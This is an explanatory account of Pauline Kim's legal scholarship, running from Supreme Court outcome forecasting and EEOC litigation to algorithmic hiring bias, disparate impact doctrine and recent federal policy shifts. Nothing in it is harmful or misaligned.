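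The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. The team generally sought three experts for each case, chosen for their knowledge of its subject. They could consult anything they liked, but experts on the same case did not discuss their predictions.

The model predicted 75.0% of 68 case outcomes correctly, while the experts were right in 59.1% of their 171 predictions. The experts did slightly better on the votes of individual justices, getting 67.9% right against the model's 66.7%. They did worse on case outcomes mainly because they were least accurate in predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. They were most accurate for the most liberal and most conservative justices.

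The experts also did better than the model in cases about judicial power, which mostly depended on technical points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court had to decide whether a statute stopped an employer from moving a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight judicial power cases, but the result makes sense because the six facts the model used did not include the wording of a statute.

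The size of the model's lead over the experts depends on how the experts' forecasts are counted. If the majority view among each case's experts is treated as a single forecast, the experts were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and evenly split in 7. Excluding the splits raises their success rate to 65.6%. Martin and colleagues tested two counts of this kind, and the gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either. They also cautioned that the result might differ for another term or another group of experts. A programming error had also made some of the forecasts first posted online differ from the trees' predictions, and the team corrected them.

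Lee Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* presented the contest as a meeting between political scientists, who see decisions largely as a product of politics and case facts, and legal academics, who emphasize law. But the experts also considered politics, rating the justices' policy preferences as important in about two-thirds of their survey responses, so the contest did not show that politics matters more than law. The team thought the main difference between the model and the experts was the information they used. The model gave equal weight to hundreds of cases but used almost no information about each, while the experts knew a few cases very well.

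Later researchers wanted a model that would still work when the Court's membership changed. The model in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) correctly predicted 69.7% of outcomes from 1953 to 2013. This is lower than the earlier study's 75%, but it covers sixty years of cases instead of one term.

### Lower courts and the EEOC's lawsuits

After the forecasting project, Kim wrote several articles about how higher courts influence lower ones, including "Lower Court Discretion" (2007) and "Beyond Principal-Agent Theories" (2011). She joined the core faculty of Washington University's Center for Empirical Research in the Law in 2006 and became its co-director in 2014. The center's work has also included a joint project with the Oglala Sioux Tribe to digitize tribal law, according to Kim's 2019 CV from the university's law school.

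Her largest study of trial courts was the EEOC Litigation Project, with Martin and the legal scholar Margo Schlanger. The National Science Foundation supported it with a grant of $213,999 from 2007 to 2009, with Kim as principal investigator. The team collected data on lawsuits that the EEOC brought in federal court between 1997 and 2006, recording the participants, motions, events and outcome of each case. The data cover much more than judges' written opinions, which is useful because many lawsuits settle before a judge decides who was right.

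Kim's drug-testing research had shown that workers who sue alone rarely seek company-wide changes, which the EEOC can also pursue. The Supreme Court held in *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980) that the agency can sue on behalf of a group without having a court certify a class action. The agency can seek money as well as an order that changes how a company hires or promotes people.

"The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Structural Reform of the American Workplace" (2014), by Kim and Schlanger, examines the agency's role in structural reform, which means changing an organization's practices instead of only compensating the people it has harmed. Court records are good evidence of what employers agreed or were ordered to do, but finding out whether they then treated workers differently would require evidence from inside the workplace. Kim returned to the agency's role in a 2015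 article on systemic discrimination, and by 2019 she was also studying when the agency files lawsuits.

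## The move to hiring algorithms and workplace AI

By the mid-2010s, employers could buy software that predicted which applicants would sell the most or stay the longest. Some vendors drew on people's social media habits, while others had applicants play computer games and recorded how long they hesitated before each decision. Kim's privacy articles had mostly concerned which facts an employer may collect, but these products also raised the question of what an employer may infer from those facts.

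### From collecting facts to inferring them

In *People Analytics and the Regulation of Information*, Kim and Erika Hanson (2016) examined the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that governs companies selling reports about consumers. An employer that wants such a report on an applicant must tell her so in a separate document and get her written permission. If it plans to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy so that she can try to correct mistakes. A careless employer can easily get the paperwork wrong, and a willful violation can cost it up to $1,000 per person, plus any punitive damages.

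These rules help an applicant whose report lists someone else's conviction, but they do little for an applicant with an accurate report whose habits resemble those of people who quit early. Kim and Hanson concluded that a purely procedural law could not do much about invasive data collection or discriminatory algorithms.

Kim's *Data Mining and the Challenges of Protecting Employee Privacy Under U.S. Law* (2019) extended this criticism to the privacy tort and to the laws on medical and genetic information. All assume that lawmakers can identify sensitive information and protect it. Data mining weakens that assumption because it can derive sensitive facts from trivial ones. The retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to infer which customers were in early pregnancy and sent them coupons for baby products. Such inferences remove much of the advantage Kim had earlier seen in genetic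 privacy rules.

### How a hiring model becomes biased

A predictive algorithm finds patterns in past data and uses them to score or rank people. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Kim explained how this can harm protected groups even if nobody intends it. She built on a catalogue of such problems by the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

The designer must first choose a target variable, the outcome the model will predict. A computer cannot count "good employees", so the designer substitutes something measurable, such as sales or time in the job. The choice can exclude people who would do the job well. In her January 2023 statement to the EEOC, *Testimony of Pauline Kim*, Kim gave the example of a model that favors applicants least likely to leave paid work. Such a model would reject a disproportionate number of women of childbearing age and people with disabilities.

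The model then learns from training data, a set of past cases. If these include ratings by prejudiced supervisors, the model treats the ratings as correct. Amazon's screening model had a related problem, according to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination*, a summary of Kim's recent work. The model gave lower ratings to applicants from women's colleges because it had learned from the records of a largely male workforce.

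Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts can stand in for them. The analytics company Evolv found that people who lived close to work stayed longer in their jobs. It left distance out of its hiring model because housing patterns in many cities follow race.

Removing race from the data can even make a model less fair. Kim imagined a workforce in which military service predicts better performance among Black workers and slightly worse performance among white workers. If most of the data come from white workers, a model that ignores race will give lower scores to all veterans, including the Black veterans for whom service is a good sign.

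Hiring models are also hard to correct because employers see only the work of the people they hire. An employer that rejects a good applicant cannot discover the error. In Kim's Supreme Court forecasting project, by contrast, the Court's decisions eventually showed which predictions were wrong.

### Classification bias and the limits of existing doctrine

Kim proposed the term "classification bias" for the use of sorting or scoring systems in ways that worsen inequality by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Kim called traditional disparate impact doctrine, seemingly the obvious legal response, "a poor fit".

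Kim's main objection concerned the employer's defense that a practice is "job related". Courts developed the doctrine largely in cases about written tests, which psychologists designed to measure particular abilities, but data mining needs no theory about what makes someone good at a job. One study found that employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. Another found a correlation between "liking" curly fries on Facebook and intelligence. If a correlation with some measure of performance were enough to make a practice "job related", almost any competently built model would pass, because its builder looked for such correlations when making it.

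Barocas and Selbst had concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" many such models, but Kim disagreed. Section 703(a)(2) forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Lawyers usually treat this as the source of disparate impact law. But when Congress codified the doctrine in 1991, it put the details in a new subsection and left the older text unchanged. Kim argued that the older text could therefore prohibit classification bias directly.

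A court could easily read the same history the other way. The Supreme Court has said that disparate impact doctrine itself rests on section 703(a)(2), so the 1991 provisions may simply explain how that section works. Kim's proposals do not depend on her reading, however, because she argued that courts could instead adapt disparate impact doctrine. She wanted four changes:

- Employers should keep data on race and sex so that they can test their models for bias.
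- A worker should be able to begin a case by showing that a model disadvantages a protected group in its own training data, without collecting separate figures on the local labor market.
- The employer should have to prove that its data are sound and that the model measures something meaningful for the job.
- An employer should have a "bottom-line" defense if its whole selection process has no discriminatory effect, even if one part does.

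The last proposal is the hardest to reconcile with precedent. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees failed a written promotion test at a higher rate than white employees. The employer then promoted more of the Black employees who had passed, and ended up promoting 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court still voted 5–4 to reject the bottom-line defense, because Title VII protects each person's chance to compete.

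Kim thought algorithms needed a different rule because their harm falls mainly on groups, and because an employer liable for every step might prefer not to look for bias. But an applicant rejected by a faulty model gains nothing when the employer later hires someone else of the same race. The defense would also encourage employers to watch their racial totals, which is what critics of disparate impact complain about.

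### Four requests to the EEOC

By 2023 Kim was asking for narrower changes that the EEOC could make through guidance. In her testimony she asked it to state that:

- an employer cannot defend a model with a disparate impact by statistical correlation alone;
- employers have a duty to explore less discriminatory alternatives;
- correcting a model to prevent a disparate impact is not disparate treatment;
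- online job platforms have certain legal responsibilities, which the agency should spell out.

The first request would also affect software vendors, because an employer that has to show that a model measures real job skills has a reason to question the vendor before buying.

The third responds to some scholars' worry that, under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer that fixed a racially skewed model would be committing disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had done so by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kim replied that the firefighters had studied for an announced exam and then lost their results, while applicants have no comparable claim to a particular algorithm. The *Ricci* majority also allowed employers to consider fairness to all races while designing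 a test.

Kim developed this argument in "Race-Aware Algorithms" (2022). In her testimony, she said an employer may use data on race to examine or repair a model, as long as it does not base decisions about individual workers on their race. For example, a designer might add records of an underrepresented group to the training data.

This reading of *Ricci* is persuasive, but it may not settle the constitutional question. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) warn in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the Supreme Court's growing insistence on colorblindness threatens even voluntary efforts to make AI fairer. The Court could object to an employer choosing between two models because one has a smaller racial disparity, since that choice takes race into account even if neither model uses race to score anyone.

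The request about platforms draws on "Manipulating Opportunity" (2020), Kim's article on the algorithms that determine which job openings people see. Studies had found that such systems distributed job advertisements along racial and gender lines even when the employer asked for neutral targeting. Title VII covers "employment agencies", but it is unclear whether the term includes a social network or a job-matching site.

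Kim also warned the EEOC against accepting checklists as proof of compliance. Many companies had responded to the threat of sexual harassment suits with procedures that signaled good faith but did little about harassment. In 2017 she had suggested that models meeting official standards might receive a presumption of legality, but in 2023 she said such defenses could protect practices that later prove harmful.

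### Choosing among equally accurate models

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), which Kim co-wrote, challenged the assumption, often made by employers, that a fairer model must be less accurate. Computer scientists have shown that a prediction problem usually has many solutions that perform equally well, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, and so affect men and women differently.

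In an invented example, a company tests two models on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and finds them equally accurate. Model A selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Model B selects 48% of the men and 42% of the women, which is 20 fewer men and 120 more women. If the company had stopped after building Model A, it would never have known that it had this choice.

A worker who has neither the model nor its data would find it hard to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues would require the employer to show, as part of its defense, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want new regulations to require such searches. In a favorable review, *Debunking AI's Supposed Fairness-accuracy Tradeoff*, Ohm (2024) drew the lesson that developers should not settle for the first model that works. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank,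 gave the article its Privacy Papers for Policymakers award, according to WashU Law.

It is hard to decide when a search has been reasonable, because a company could always build one more model. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examined the limits of these searches and ways around them. Barocas was also one of Kim's co-authors on the earlier article. Kim noted in her testimony that a model may behave differently with real applicants than with its training data. Model B might therefore lose its advantage once the company starts using it, so the company would have to keep checking.

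Companies also need a way to measure disparities. The most familiar is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example, women's rate is 60% of men's under Model A, which fails, and 87.5% under Model B, which passes.

In a 2024 article, Kim and Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist, warned that the four-fifths rule and similar tests are limited measures of fairness. A shop that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails the test, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A large company that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes, though it selects 900 fewer women than men. The ratio also cannot show whether the model measures anything relevant to the job.

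### Lawsuits and regulation

Kim doubted from the start that lawsuits alone could control biased algorithms. A worker would need expensive experts to prove her case, and the usual remedy would be an order to change the model, not a large payment. The EEOC could bring cases itself, but it was already receiving nearly 100,000 complaints a year. Tougher liability might discourage employers from checking their models. In 2017 Kim mentioned several alternatives, including requiring approval before an algorithm could be used, as with new drugs.

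Her more recent work combines discrimination law with regulatory oversight. According to The Regulatory Review, she argues that mandatory audits and disclosure could catch problems before they harm anyone. She would also keep workers' right to sue, because an audit does not compensate a worker who has already lost a job.

The federal government has since moved in the opposite direction. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which called for eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give enforcement a low priority, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). Trump claimed in the order that the doctrine practically forces employers to balance their workforces by race.

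Kim responded with an op-ed in The Hill, *In attacking ‘disparate impact,’ Trump turns civil rights upside-down*, which WashU Law announced on June 5, 2025. She argued that the doctrine promotes hiring on merit because it makes employers show that their requirements matter for the job. In *Griggs*, the company had begun to require a high school diploma for jobs that white employees without one were already doing satisfactorily. She also pointed out that few disparate impact cases succeed and that racial disparities persist in many occupations. This is good evidence against the claim that the law forces employers in general to balance their workforces by race, but it also shows how little the doctrine has helped workers.

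The retreat continued after the op-ed. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for recipients of federal funds, as Banks and colleagues describe. Three days after its June 2026 opinion on Title VII, the department issued another concluding that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* reports that the president also told the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws and, in December 2025, to set up a task force to sue over state regulation of AI.

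Workers can still bring their own Title VII cases, but the change is especially damaging to Kim's proposals on algorithms, which relied on the EEOC for guidance and audits because rejected applicants cannot examine the models. Under the Title VII opinion, workers also have to search for a better alternative, while Kim and her co-authors want employers to do it.

### Whether disparate impact law suits algorithms after all

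In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), Yunsieg P. Kim and Jacob Eisler argue that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against people. They cite Pauline Kim's "poor fit" argument as part of a near-consensus that, in their view, wrongly holds the opposite. (Yunsieg P. Kim, of Hofstra University, is a different scholar from Pauline Kim.)

Suing over human decisions can be difficult. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million workers, partly because thousands of managers had made their own choices and the workers could not point to a common practice. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can run it again with altered applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a company that sells hiring software, a federal court described the company's AI recommendation system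 as a "unified policy" and allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed. At this stage, a worker only has to show that a model's results differ by group, even if nobody can explain how it works.

Kim and Eisler are right about this first stage of a case, except that they treat a trained model as fixed. Pauline Kim noted that some hiring systems keep updating, so a worker who tests one today may not be testing the version that rejected her. Employers would have to preserve old versions for the evidence to be as clean as Kim and Eisler suggest.

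The employer's defense is a bigger problem for their argument. Kim and Eisler expect a company to struggle to justify a model it cannot explain, but that is true only if the court demands an explanation. If the court accepts a correlation with job performance, the company can defend the model without understanding it. The advantage they see in existing law therefore depends on the rule that Pauline Kim asked the EEOC to adopt in 2023. They also rely on *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* for the point that workers can propose and test alternatives.

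The two positions are closer than the criticism implies. Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that Title VII already covered algorithms and that courts needed to adjust how they applied it.

Both sides also agree that applicants lack information. The plaintiff in *Mobley* applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. Such an applicant might suspect that a computer rejected him, but he sees only his own results. Kim and Eisler think this lack of information, more than any defect in the law, explains why successful cases are rare. They propose letting testers send fictitious applications, requiring employers to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to audit the aggregate results.

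The proposed audits would not require companies to disclose source code or trade secrets, so employers should find them easier to accept. Aggregate results could show that a model rejects more women than men, but not whether the model was trained on biased ratings or whether the company chose it over a fairer version. Workers would still need access to that evidence, or Pauline Kim's rule requiring employers to produce it.
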